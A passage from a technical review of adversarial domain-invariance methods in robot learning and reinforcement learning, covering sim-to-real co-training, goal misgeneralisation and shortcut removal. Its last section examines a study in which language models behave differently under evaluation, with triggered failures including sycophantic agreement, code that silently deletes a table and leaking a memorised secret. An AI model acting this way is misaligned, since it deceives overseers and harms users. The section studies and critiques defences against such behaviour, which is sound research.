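Most of these objections are to matching the complete feature distributions, and several methods ask for less.

#### Matching within each action

An obvious change is to compare only states that have the same best action. In the 80/20 example, the features of "left" states in level A would have to match those of "left" states in level B, and likewise for "right". Features that encode only the best action meet this requirement, so a perfect policy is possible. The penalty now targets $I(Z;L|A^*)$, where $A^*$ is the best action, instead of $I(Z;L)$.

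Classification and fairness research arrived at the same idea. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* matches features within each class and lets the classes occur in different proportions. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) applies the idea to predictions. If the correct answer is "yes" more often in one group than in another, a perfect predictor can satisfy a requirement of equal error rates, but not one of equal rates of "yes".

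The difficulty is knowing the best action. Demonstrations include actions, and *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) uses them to match features and actions jointly, so that images that require similar actions get similar features in either domain. A reinforcement learning agent has only its current policy, which is poor early in training. In a target domain without rewards, the policy's action labels may not help at all. The policy on the mirrored poles would label every brown pole with the wrong push, and the features would match perfectly within each action under those labels.

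#### Allowing different proportions

Another option is to keep a single comparison but make it less strict. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, require only that no feature value be much more common in the target than in the source:

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)} \le 1+\beta \quad\text{for all } z.$$

With $\beta = 0$, the distributions have to be identical. If level A is the source and level B the target, "right" is best in 20% of source states and 80% of target states. The ratio is 4, so $\beta = 3$ allows a perfect policy. A brightness value that never occurs in the source still violates the condition, so the penalty can continue to remove background colour. However, someone has to choose $\beta$ without knowing the true proportions in the target.

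Support alignment is looser still and requires only that target features fall somewhere in the range of the source features, regardless of how often. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* calls it a promising successor to adversarial matching. But neither version prevents wrong pairings, because the mirrored poles have a ratio of exactly 1 everywhere and so satisfy even the strictest condition.

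Matching the domains' features as closely as possible may not give the best performance. *BEACON* (2026) tested a method that directly minimised the difference between the features in two simulated robot tasks. It achieved the closest match on both, but not the highest success rate.

#### Leaving part of the agent unpenalised

A designer can also penalise only some of the features, as IDAAC does by leaving its value network unpenalised. Penalising only part of the policy's own features is riskier, because the encoder can store the background colour in the other part.

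The unpenalised part is safer if the designer decides what goes into it. In the example where the cart's motor is twice as strong when the background is green, the policy could receive the motor's strength as a separate input while the penalty removes the colour. The policy would then push correctly even if a strong motor appeared with a new background. If nobody can measure the strength, the agent has to infer it from how the cart responded to earlier pushes, which again requires a memory that the penalty does not apply to.

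Bertran and colleagues put level-specific behavior into separate policies. They divided 500 CoinRun levels into subsets and trained one policy per subset on a shared encoder. The average of these policies collected the training data and played the new levels, so a risky jump that works in only one subset had little influence on the agent's actions. The average test return was 8.23, compared with 7.99 for a single policy with weight decay and image augmentation. This difference is smaller than the combined uncertainty of the two scores, so it is not well established that the separate policies helped.

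### When removal does no harm

Removing level information is harmless if the remaining features are enough to choose the best action by the same rule in every level. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers. Their upper bound on the target error has three terms: the source error, the distance between the feature distributions, and the disagreement between the domains' correct labels for the same features. If that disagreement is zero, matching the distributions while keeping the source error low is enough to ensure a low target error. Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar condition, showing that uncertainty about the level does not matter if one policy is optimal in every environment the agent might be in.

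The states that need different features must also occur equally often in each level. A block MDP family meets both conditions if episodes start the same way and the same policy collects the data in every domain. An encoder that outputs the hidden state then carries no information about the level and loses nothing the agent needs. DARL's four backgrounds come close to this case. So do the modified Procgen games in WAPPO's experiments, although the behaviour recorded in the target buffer may differ from the current policy's. The 200 seeds of ordinary Procgen do not, because each has its own layout.

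Even when states occur in equal proportions across domains, the penalty doesn't determine how they are paired, so training needs another signal to match each state to its counterpart. Rewards can provide this signal if all the training domains have them. In a target domain without rewards, recorded actions and consecutive frames can provide it.

If a reasonably good policy already exists for the training levels, a designer can check part of this before choosing a penalty by training a classifier to identify the level from the policy's actions alone. Features that suffice to reproduce those actions must carry at least as much information about the level as the actions do. If the classifier does better than chance, any penalty strong enough to reduce an optimal discriminator to chance will also change what the agent does. Otherwise, a penalty could in principle remove all the level information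 from the features.

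## Moving robot policies from simulation to reality

A simulated kitchen looks different from a real one, and its objects move differently because the simulator only approximates friction, mass and contact. Hiding the domain is justified only for the difference in appearance, as with the cart whose motor is stronger in one domain. If a mug slides further in simulation than on a real table, a policy that can't tell the kitchens apart will push it too hard or too softly in at least one of them.

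Demonstrations can add to the problem. If a planning program controls the simulated robot and a person controls the real one, the recorded actions may differ even when the physics is the same.

### Early experiments on appearance

Early studies used simulation largely to teach robots what to look for. Tzeng, Devin and colleagues (2015), in *Adapting Deep Visuomotor Representations with Weak Pairwise Constraints*, combined the maximum-uncertainty loss with a loss that pulls together the features of paired simulated and real images. They first had a network locate the gripper of a PR2 robot in real images:

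| Training | Average error (cm) |
|---|---|
| 1,005 simulated images | 25.4 |
| Simulated images and the confusion loss, no real labels | 6.7 |
| Five labelled real images | 4.4 |
| Simulated images, five labelled real images and the pair loss | 5.2 |
| The same images with both losses | 4.0 |
| 1,000 labelled real images | 0.9 |

The confusion loss removed most of the error without any real labels, but using five labelled real images without the loss removed more. The camera's viewpoint differed slightly between the simulator and reality, and matching the overall feature distributions does not teach the network how the two views correspond.

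The robot then had to hang a loop of rope on a hook. The training set had 4,000 simulated images labelled with the hook's position and 100 unlabelled real images. Each real image was paired with the simulated image whose features were most similar, according to a network trained on the simulated images. With these pairs, the robot succeeded in 76.2% of 42 attempts, compared with 38.1% using simulated images alone. Random pairs gave 33.3%, although that version also had the confusion loss, so wrong pairs cancelled any benefit of matching the distributions. No version used the confusion loss without pairs, so the loss's own contribution is unknown. The loss did not improve the pairing, since the hook positions within a pair differed by 6.1 cm on average with it and 5.9 cm without it.

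The robot learned its movements in the real world, so errors in the simulated physics could not affect them. Tzeng, Devin and colleagues left the difference between simulated and real physics to future work.

*Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (2017) used adversarial training for a robot arm reaching for an object on a cluttered table. The method needed only 93 labelled and 186 unlabelled real images, and the adversarial step halved the labelled real data required. The arm succeeded in 97.8% of attempts, with a median error of 1.8 cm, but only after further training of the vision and control networks together, which improved accuracy by 37.9%. Reaching also involves little contact, so friction and mass matter less than in pushing or assembly.

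Physics matters more in grasping, because a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality. In *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping*, Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict from camera images whether a movement would lead to a successful grasp. The robot used these predictions to keep correcting its movement. The researchers combined gradient reversal with a second network, GraspGAN, that made simulated images look real. They tested their systems in 25,704 real grasps of 36 objects not in the training data.

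Simulation and domain adaptation reduced the number of real samples needed for a given success rate by a factor of up to 50. With GraspGAN and real images without success labels, the robot did about as well as with 939,777 labelled real samples. Both results combine the effects of the simulator, the image translation and the feature penalty, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect. Bousmalis and colleagues also randomized the simulated objects and scenes, which can make a network less sensitive to appearance without a discriminator.

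### When the policy needs to know where it is

More recent work relies on co-training, in which one policy learns from simulated and real demonstrations together. This is usually a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers over several steps into a short sequence of actions. If the demonstrations contain two ways to do something, a diffusion policy can pick one instead of averaging them. It learns by imitation from a fixed dataset, so a discriminator attached to it would not be trained on shifting data, as it would be with a PPO agent.

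*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Trained on 50 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. Adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 19 of 20 at the best mixing ratio. With only 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised successes from 2 to 14 out of 20.

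The successful policies kept much of the information about the domain, although their later layers could have discarded it. In four co-trained policies, probes distinguished simulation from reality with 100% accuracy from the encoder's features and with 74% to 93% accuracy from the last layer before the output.

To find out whether policies needed to tell the simulated and real domains apart, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator, where they could change the appearance and physics separately and test each policy 200 times. When the physics differed, making the two domains look identical lowered the success rate, and adding an explicit domain label to the policy's input restored it. When the physics was the same, identical appearance raised the success rate. This is strong evidence that the policy used appearance to tell which physics applied, but it comes from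 a single task, and none of the policies had an adversarial penalty.

A more accurate simulator avoids the conflict. Policies trained with no difference in physics did 15.5% better than those trained with the smallest difference tested.

### Disjoint, partly aligned and overlapping features

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, by Yu Lei and colleagues, explains these results by how far the features of the two domains overlap. Let $w$ be the share of training examples from the target domain, and let $p_T(z)$ and $p_S(z)$ say how common a feature value $z$ is in the target and in simulation. In a simplified version of their analysis, a perfectly trained policy that sees $z$ imitates the target demonstrations with probability

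$$r(z) = \frac{w\,p_T(z)}{w\,p_T(z) + (1-w)\,p_S(z)}$$

and the simulated ones otherwise.

Suppose that a box needs a 2 cm push in simulation and a 3 cm push in reality, and that 10% of the training examples are real. There are three cases:

- **Disjoint:** The feature never occurs in simulation, so $r$ is 1. The robot always makes the 3 cm push, but it learns nothing from the simulated demonstrations.
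- **Overlapping:** The feature is equally common in both domains, so $r$ is 0.1. The real robot makes the simulated push nine times out of ten.
- **Partly aligned:** The feature is, say, 81 times as common in reality, so $r$ is 0.9. The robot mostly makes the right push, and where real demonstrations are missing, it can still borrow from simulated ones with similar features.

A diffusion policy would rarely output 2.5 cm in the overlapping case. Both sets of demonstrations influence the result early in the refinement, but later steps move it towards one of them. The robot therefore switches between two pushes, one of which is wrong for its domain.

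The formula also connects the policy to the discriminator, because $r(z)$, the probability that an example with feature $z$ came from the target domain, is what an optimal discriminator would output when trained on the same mixture. If the penalty makes that discriminator output 10% for every example, the policy has to mix the two pushes in the same proportion. This mixing is harmless when the correct actions are the same in both domains.

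Lei and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with about 30 target examples and 3,000 source examples, where they could set the distance between the domains. When the domains' features were disjoint, the network did about as well as one trained on the target examples alone. When the features overlapped, its outputs scattered between the domains. At an intermediate distance, it reproduced the target pattern well, even in regions without target examples. The distance explained about half of the variation in error, and the mixing ratio explained about 20%.

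### What co-training does to the features

The robot experiments covered assembling a nut, hanging up a mug, and putting a mug away in a drawer. Each task had about 3,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 from the target, which was either a real robot or a second simulator. Lei and colleagues varied $w$ from 0 to 1. In the simulated tests, the best results came from using 1.6% to 30% target data.

In this range, the features of the two domains moved closer together without any penalty. Smaller Wasserstein distances generally went with higher success rates, and most correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8 in strength. The correlation could turn negative when only the physics differed, a setting in which Lei and colleagues changed the objects' mass, friction and size but kept their appearance similar. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse in this setting than when the appearance differed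 as well, which agrees with the results from block pushing.

The correlations don't prove that alignment causes success, because the mixing ratio affects both. With very little target data, for instance, a policy could have poorly aligned features and also fail for lack of relevant demonstrations. A separate experiment provides more direct evidence. Lei and colleagues attached a domain classifier without gradient reversal, which rewarded the encoder for keeping the domains apart:

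| Task | Co-training | With a reward for separation |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mug cleanup | 0.44 | 0.415 |
| Mug hanging | 0.27 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Performance fell slightly on all three tasks. If each result comes from 200 trials, the number used for each simulated policy, the average drop is a little under two standard errors.

Small probes still identified the domain with close to 100% accuracy in every setting, including those where the features overlapped in two-dimensional plots. One reason may be that the researchers measured alignment by normalising each domain's features separately and then calculating the Wasserstein distance. If the normalisation subtracts each domain's average, it removes any constant offset between the domains from the measured distance, but a probe can still use that offset.

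A further experiment varied the weight of an adversarial penalty. At a weight of 0.05, the features moved closer together but still revealed the domain. At 0.5, the penalty aligned them strongly and suppressed domain information, but closer alignment was then associated with lower success. The weight can therefore be too high as well as too low.

### Combining the penalty with a domain label

If the policy needs information about the domain but its visual features work better when they are similar across domains, a designer can provide the domain separately. Lei and colleagues add a label for simulation or reality to the encoder's features and apply the adversarial penalty only to the features. Training then puts less pressure on the encoder to preserve traces of the domain, because the label already gives the policy that information. A robot's operator always knows whether the robot is real,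 so providing the label takes no extra work. The label would not help in a third domain that has no label of its own.

During training, they leave out the label 20% of the time, so the same network also learns to act without knowing the domain. This makes it possible to blend the two predictions when the robot acts. At each refinement step, let $s_{\text{label}}$ be the network's proposed correction when it knows the domain and $s_{\text{none}}$ its correction when it does not. The robot uses

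$$(1+g)\,s_{\text{label}} - g\,s_{\text{none}},$$

where $g$ is the guidance strength. At $g = 0$, only the labelled prediction counts. A positive $g$ exaggerates what is specific to the domain, and $g = -0.5$ is a plain average of the two predictions. For example, if the corrections are 4 with the label and 3 without it, the robot uses 3.5 at $g=-0.5$ and 5 at $g=1$.

Lei and colleagues tested each co-training method on the real robot with 1.6%, 10% and 30% target data, running 30 trials per task at each ratio. The table gives successes out of 30. The task columns show the best result across the three ratios, and the last column averages all nine results.

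| Method | Nut assembly | Mug cleanup | Mug hanging | Average of the best | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 11 | 8 | 6 | 8.3 | – |
| Co-training | 17 | 16 | 13 | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| Optimal transport | 17 | 15 | 11 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Adversarial penalty | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| Domain label | 15 | 17 | 14 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Penalty and label, $g=0$ | 20 | 19 | 17 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
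| Penalty and label, $g=-0.5$ | 23 | 22 | 18 | 21.0 | 16.3 |

(The paper gives slightly different averages for real data only, 8.6, and for the penalty and label at $g=0$, 18.6.)

With 30 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.7 successes, so the differences between the first four co-training methods could easily be due to chance. Choosing the best ratio after the test also inflates the co-training scores. If three policies each had a true success rate of 50%, the best of their scores would average about 17 out of 30. The comparison with the policy trained only on real data is therefore too favourable to co-training, because there was no ratio to choose for that policy.

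The gain from combining the penalty with a label is better supported. All the co-training methods chose from the same ratios, and the combination is also ahead across all nine results. At $g=0$, it succeeded in 141 of 270 trials, compared with 104 for plain co-training, a difference of about three standard errors. The standard error does not include variation between training runs, which could be considerable if each result comes from a single trained policy.

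The benefit of a guidance strength of −0.5 is less clear, since it raised the total only from 141 to 147. No real-robot test used −0.5 with a label but no penalty, so the fair test of the penalty is at $g=0$, where the penalty raised the average from 15.3 to 18.7. Wei and colleagues had found that positive guidance did not improve on ordinary co-training, so both studies give reason not to exaggerate the difference between the domains.

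In simulation, the penalty alone had improved on co-training at the same three ratios. It made results worse when one domain dominated the training data. The benefit may not have carried over to the real robot because the robot differed from the simulator in more ways than the second simulator did. But with so few real trials, a small benefit could also have gone unnoticed.

### Human hands and robot hands

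An adversarial penalty should cause less trouble if actions mean the same thing in both domains. In *In-N-On*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) arranged this by describing demonstrations by people and humanoid robots in terms of the head's position, the wrists relative to the head, and the fingertips. Separate software converted these movements into commands for a particular robot, so the policy did not have to learn different joint angles for each body.

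The model trained first on over 1,000 hours of varied recordings, mostly of people, and then on more than 20 hours of recordings of the target tasks. Without a penalty, a small probe distinguished human from robot data with 100% accuracy on held-out examples. With gradient reversal, the probe's probabilities clustered around 50%, though a larger probe might still find a difference.

The effect on behaviour is much less certain. Cai and colleagues tested the penalty on a two-handed pouring task with a single robot demonstration. Successes rose from 3 to 5 out of 20, a difference of less than one standard error. With the penalty, the right hand's grasp succeeded 16 times instead of 17, and the left hand's 7 times instead of 5.

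Human data had a much larger effect when the robot had to pick a named object that was missing from the robot demonstrations. The robot succeeded 15 of 30 times without human data and 30 of 30 times with it. The researchers did not repeat this test without the discriminator, so we can't tell whether hiding the domain caused the improvement.

These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues. In block pushing, the policy itself had to adapt to different physics, whereas here the conversion software handles many of the differences between bodies. Information about which body it is controlling is therefore less useful to the policy. The software can't remove every difference, because a robot hand may still grip with a different force or friction than a human one.

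### Matching some demonstrations and discounting others

A simulator usually covers many situations that the real demonstrations do not, so matching all the features pairs some simulated states with real ones that don't correspond to them. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, by Shuo Cheng and colleagues, avoids this with unbalanced optimal transport, which relaxes the Wasserstein distance by letting some features stay unmatched in return for a penalty. Simulated states with no real counterpart then have less influence on the encoder.

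The method matches examples by comparing both their visual features and the robot's pose. The original idea was to compare actions, but Cheng and colleagues replaced them with the pose because simulated and real controllers can record different actions for similar behaviour. They also draw each batch from pairs of demonstrations with similar movements, so that a match is likely to exist.

Image-based policies trained with the method had an average success rate of 0.40 over three tasks on a real robot, compared with 0.10 for plain co-training and 0 for real data alone. The tests used situations that only the simulated demonstrations covered, such as new starting positions or textures. With 3D point clouds instead of images, the rates over six tests were 0.67 for the method and 0.50 for plain co-training. These are useful gains in a difficult setting, but the method addresses only differences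 in appearance. The tasks involve slow movements and firm grasps, where errors in the simulated physics matter less.

*BEACON* changes how much the policy learns from each simulated example instead of changing the features. It measures the distance in the policy's feature space from a short stretch of a simulated demonstration to the nearest real ones, then divides this by the typical distance between real examples. Stretches that are far from any real example, or that the policy imitates poorly, get less weight. The method updates these weights as the policy learns. The policy can still recognise the domain, and the weighting is meant to limit the harm from unsuitable demonstrations.

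The study compared it with unbalanced optimal transport and with a method that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another measure of the difference between two distributions. The table gives average scores on three tasks. The simulated tests changed only the textures, while the real ones also involved different physics. One of the three tasks differed between the simulated and real tests.

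| Method | Simulation, new textures | Real robot | Real robot, new starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| MMD | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Unbalanced optimal transport | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| BEACON | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

MMD came closest to hiding the domain. In two simulated tasks, a linear probe identified the domain no better than chance from MMD's features, but made no errors with co-training's features and almost none with optimal transport's. MMD performed nearly as well as BEACON when only the textures changed. On the real robot, it lost its advantage over co-training when the starting positions were new. In the strictest version of the real-robot block-stacking test, MMD succeeded in one of 20 trials, co-training in three and BEACON in seven.

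One would expect this pattern if hiding the domain helps with appearance but not with physics. It is weaker evidence than the block-pushing experiments, because the real tests also differed from the simulated ones in lighting, cameras and the number of demonstrations.

The two studies report conflicting results for MMD. In the simulated image-based tests by Cheng and colleagues, it scored 0.50, well below the 0.71 of plain co-training, while in *BEACON* it scored nearly twice as high as co-training. The baseline's settings may explain part of the difference. When *BEACON* gave all simulated examples a single, carefully chosen weight, the co-training score rose from 0.32 to 0.45 without any alignment. An alignment method can therefore look better than it is if the co-training baseline uses a poor mixing ratio.

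BEACON's real-robot score of 0.79 can't be compared directly with the 21 out of 30 for the adversarial penalty with a domain label, because the tasks and scoring differ. Mug cleanup in *BEACON* gives half credit for partial success. The two methods change different parts of training, so a designer could combine them, but neither study tried this.

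## Shortcuts, wrong goals and evaluation cues

An agent can learn a wrong rule that works in every training domain, and hiding the domain does nothing to correct it. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "go right" earns as much reward as "go to the coin". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

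### Why a level penalty leaves "go right" alone

If the encoder outputs the same "go right" feature in every frame, the feature has the same distribution in every level. $I(Z;L)$ is then zero, and a level penalty does not push the encoder to change the feature. In general, these penalties act only on features whose distribution varies with the label the discriminator learns to predict.

The penalty may favour the wrong rule, "go right". Suppose the coin lies at one of four equally common heights, depending on the level. In frames where the coin is visible, a feature that encodes its height carries 2 bits of level information, while "go right" carries none. IDAAC's order penalty has a similar bias, because the coin comes into view only near the end of a training episode. The effect would probably be slight with IDAAC's small penalty weight. The IDAAC experiments did not include moved coins.

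The policy and the value network can also learn different wrong rules. In 950 CoinRun images, the value network's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the value network assigned a higher value to the spot just in front of it. Correcting the value network's features therefore might not correct the policy.

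### Levels where the two rules disagree

The agent needs levels in which the wrong rule loses reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere. Neither remedy uses a level label. The rule "go right" still carries no information about the level, but it now earns less reward than going to the coin.

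Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few such levels may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the rules disagree in 1% of levels, a policy that fails completely in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it. In their maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the rules disagreed in about 1% of levels in one game and 10% in two others.

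Their remedy also has an adversary, but it selects levels instead of examining features. It favours levels where the agent's return falls furthest below the best possible. In a maze game where the cheese is usually in the corner, agents trained this way learned to find the cheese even when only 1% of levels had it elsewhere. The adversary still has to encounter such levels or create them by editing others. In the most complex game, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible return was inaccurate.

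When several rules fit the training data, the rule an agent learns depends on which features its network learns most readily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, then gave them a choice between two other objects. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. In a similar maze, Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

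Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so a penalty added late may leave an earlier preference in place. If a penalty hides one cue, the agent may rely on the next most salient one.

### Labelling the shortcut itself

A penalty can directly discourage a wrong rule if the designer can label the cue that the rule relies on. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied policies that imitate an expert using the two latest observations. Experts often repeat their actions, so a policy can match most demonstrations by inferring the previous action and copying it. A car with this policy could stop at a red light and never start again.

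The discriminator is trained to predict the expert's previous action from the features. That action usually resembles the correct next action, so hiding it completely would remove useful information. The discriminator therefore also receives the correct next action, and the penalty trains the encoder to hide only what the next action does not already reveal about the previous one. This is a version of matching features within each action.

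On a simulated walking task, the method raised the average reward across five seeds from 592 to 1,296. The method also includes an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the features can carry. With the bottleneck alone, the reward was 962. On a hopping task, the reward was 293 without either component, 473 with the bottleneck, 683 with the adversary and 1,086 with both.

Wen and colleagues also trained a new network to predict the previous action in the hopping task. With only the correct next action as input, its mean squared error was 0.0050. Adding the ordinary policy's features reduced the error to 0.0004, but adding features trained with the adversary gave 0.0060. The adversary therefore removed nearly all the excess information about the previous action, and the agent's behaviour also changed. However, these experiments used joint positions as input, and the method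 brought no significant improvement with images.

### Task scrubbing for robot policies

A designer may know which task a robot should do but not which visual cues reveal the task. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. If every demonstration of a task has the same camera angle, the model can recognise the task from the angle and ignore the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model called π0 on one instruction from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they gave the robot the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

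Xing and colleagues trace such shortcuts to datasets assembled from separate collections. If two equally large collections have no viewpoints or tasks in common, the viewpoint provides exactly 1 bit of information about the task, because it identifies the collection. Adding viewpoints within each collection lowers the normalised measure that Xing and colleagues use, but the viewpoint still provides 1 bit. Recording both collections from shared viewpoints reduces that information. They recommend more variety and more overlap, and data augmentation where new recordings are impractical.

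*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the training with a method called task scrubbing. A discriminator learns to identify the task from the average of the visual tokens, which are feature vectors for parts of the image. Gradient reversal trains the visual part of the model to prevent this. The instruction enters separately, so the policy can still learn the task from the words.

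#### The crossed-cue test

Training pairs task A with cue A and task B with cue B. The test then gives instruction A with cue B and instruction B with cue A. Crossed success is the share of these test episodes in which the robot completes the instructed task. The shortcut rate is the share in which it attempts the task the cue suggests. An episode can count toward neither, for example if the robot misses the object.

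The table gives percentages without and with task scrubbing, averaged over three seeds. The cue was a large difference in camera angle in the first simulator and a brown or white background in the second. SmolVLA-V1 has an older language backbone than SmolVLA, and SmolVLA-VLM starts without pretraining on robot actions.

| Cue | Model | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | Success on training pairs |
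|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| Camera angle | SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| Camera angle | SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 |
| Camera angle | MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| Camera angle | π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| Camera angle | π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| Background | SmolVLA | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
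| Background | SmolVLA-V1 | 0 → 83 | 100 → 0 | 90 → 89 |
| Background | SmolVLA-VLM | 0 → 45 | 100 → 0 | 95 → 50 |
| Background | π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| Background | π0.5 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

The change in behaviour is large, and it also appeared on a real robot that placed a cup on the left or right. When the cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicated the side, SmolVLA-V1 without scrubbing followed the cues in every crossed episode. With scrubbing, it completed the instructed task in all of them. These results come from one trained model per condition and 20 trials per combination.

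The method did not always work. With the camera-angle cue, one of π0.5's three seeds still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. π0.5 also got much worse at the combinations it had trained on, as did SmolVLA-VLM with the background cue. SmolVLA never followed the cue in simulation but still failed most crossed episodes without scrubbing, so the penalty must have helped it in some way other than stopping it from doing the wrong task.

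Gerigk and colleagues chose the penalty's weight separately for each model, based on one seed's results on the crossed test, and the chosen weights ranged from 0.175 to 12. Tuning on this test makes the reported gains somewhat optimistic, and a designer who doesn't know the cue could not tune the weight this way. How to tune it using only the training combinations remains an open problem.

#### Unstable features instead of erased ones

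During training, the accuracy of both the discriminator and a second classifier, whose gradients never reached the encoder, fell to chance or below. But linear probes trained afterwards could still consistently identify the task. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that scrubbing makes the visual signal unstable without erasing it. The features that indicate the task keep changing, so the part of the model that chooses actions has to keep relearning them. The instruction is easier to rely on because its meaning stays the same.

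Accuracy below chance supports this account. With two tasks, a classifier that is wrong more than half the time has learned a rule that has since reversed. This is expected when an encoder and discriminator keep adapting to each other in a cycle. Such cycling makes adversarial training hard to control, but it may be useful here.

They also measured how strongly each input steers the model's action features. Let $S_L$ be the shift along the line between the two tasks when only the instruction changes, and $S_V$ the shift when only the visual cue changes. The language share is

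$$\frac{|S_L|}{|S_L|+|S_V|}.$$

If the instruction moves the features by 3 units and the cue moves them by 1, the instruction's share is 0.75. Scrubbing raised this share sharply during training, but a high share doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. A penalty on attention to the image pushed the share above 90% in every model tested, yet π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68% and completed only 3% of crossed episodes.

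The evidence for instability is therefore indirect. The penalty could also work by making the visual signal small or awkward to decode, so that the policy learns it more slowly than the instruction. Freezing the scrubbed encoder and training a new action network on its features could help separate these explanations. If the shortcut came back, that would favour instability, because the frozen features would no longer be changing.

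### Hiding evaluation from a language model

A language model that recognises a safety test could behave well in the test and badly in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tries to prevent this with regime-blind fine-tuning, which uses gradient reversal to train the model to hide the regime (evaluation or deployment) from a discriminator.

The argument rests on a bound. Suppose the two regimes are equally common and the same action does equal harm in both. If the model's input carries $I$ nats of information about the regime and the greatest possible harm is $B$, the average harm in the two regimes differs by at most

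$$B\sqrt{2I}.$$

With 0.01 nats, the difference is at most 14% of $B$. This bound, like the one on the gap between training and test returns, limits only the difference, so a model that does the same harm in both regimes satisfies it.

#### Three constructed failures

The experiments use simple stand-ins for evaluation and deployment:

- **False agreement:** the model says that the Earth is a sphere if the user is a scientist, and flat if the user is a flat-earther.
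- **Sabotaged code:** the model writes a harmless database query if the prompt gives the year as 2025, but adds a command that deletes a table if the year is 2026.
- **Leaked secret:** the model reveals a memorised string if the prompt contains a debug marker.

Santos-Grueiro tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The two-layer discriminator took the last token's features from the model's final block as input. In the main experiment, the reversal strength $\alpha$ rose steadily from zero over 80 training steps.

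| Failure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | Discriminator near chance from about 0.5; failure stopped only at about 1.0 | Failure stopped at about 0.375, with the discriminator still above chance, then returned |
| Sabotaged code | No effect on the failure or the discriminator up to 1.0 | Failure stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned |
| Leaked secret | Failure stopped and discriminator fell towards chance at about 0.83 | Failure stopped between about 0.44 and 0.63, returned, then stopped again |

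The failure was expected to end when the discriminator could no longer detect the regime, but this happened only with Qwen's leak. With Qwen's false agreement, the discriminator stopped detecting the regime long before the behaviour changed, while with Llama's false agreement, the behaviour changed when the regime was still detectable. The paper is inconsistent about Llama's sabotaged code. According to the text and a summary table, the discriminator did not fall to chance, but a caption describes it as near chance.

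A stronger penalty did not reliably give a better result, since all three failures returned in Llama at higher strengths. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the model found other ways to encode the regime. But strength and training time increased together, so it is unclear from the scan which of them brought the failures back. Fixed-strength runs were meant to settle this, but the strengths listed for Qwen (0.06 for false agreement and 0.50 for the leak) are well below those at which the behaviour changed in the scan, and the reported outcomes come from the scan.

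#### What the tests measured

The tests are very small. For false agreement, the training data consist of two strings, each repeated 60 times, and the test is a single fixed prompt that also appears in training. The model always picks the most likely next token, so the failure rate can only be 0% or 100%, and a drop from 100% to 0% means that one answer changed. Keyword matching decides whether an answer is a failure. One of the keywords for a flat Earth is "plane", so an answer that calls the Earth a planet would also count as a failure.

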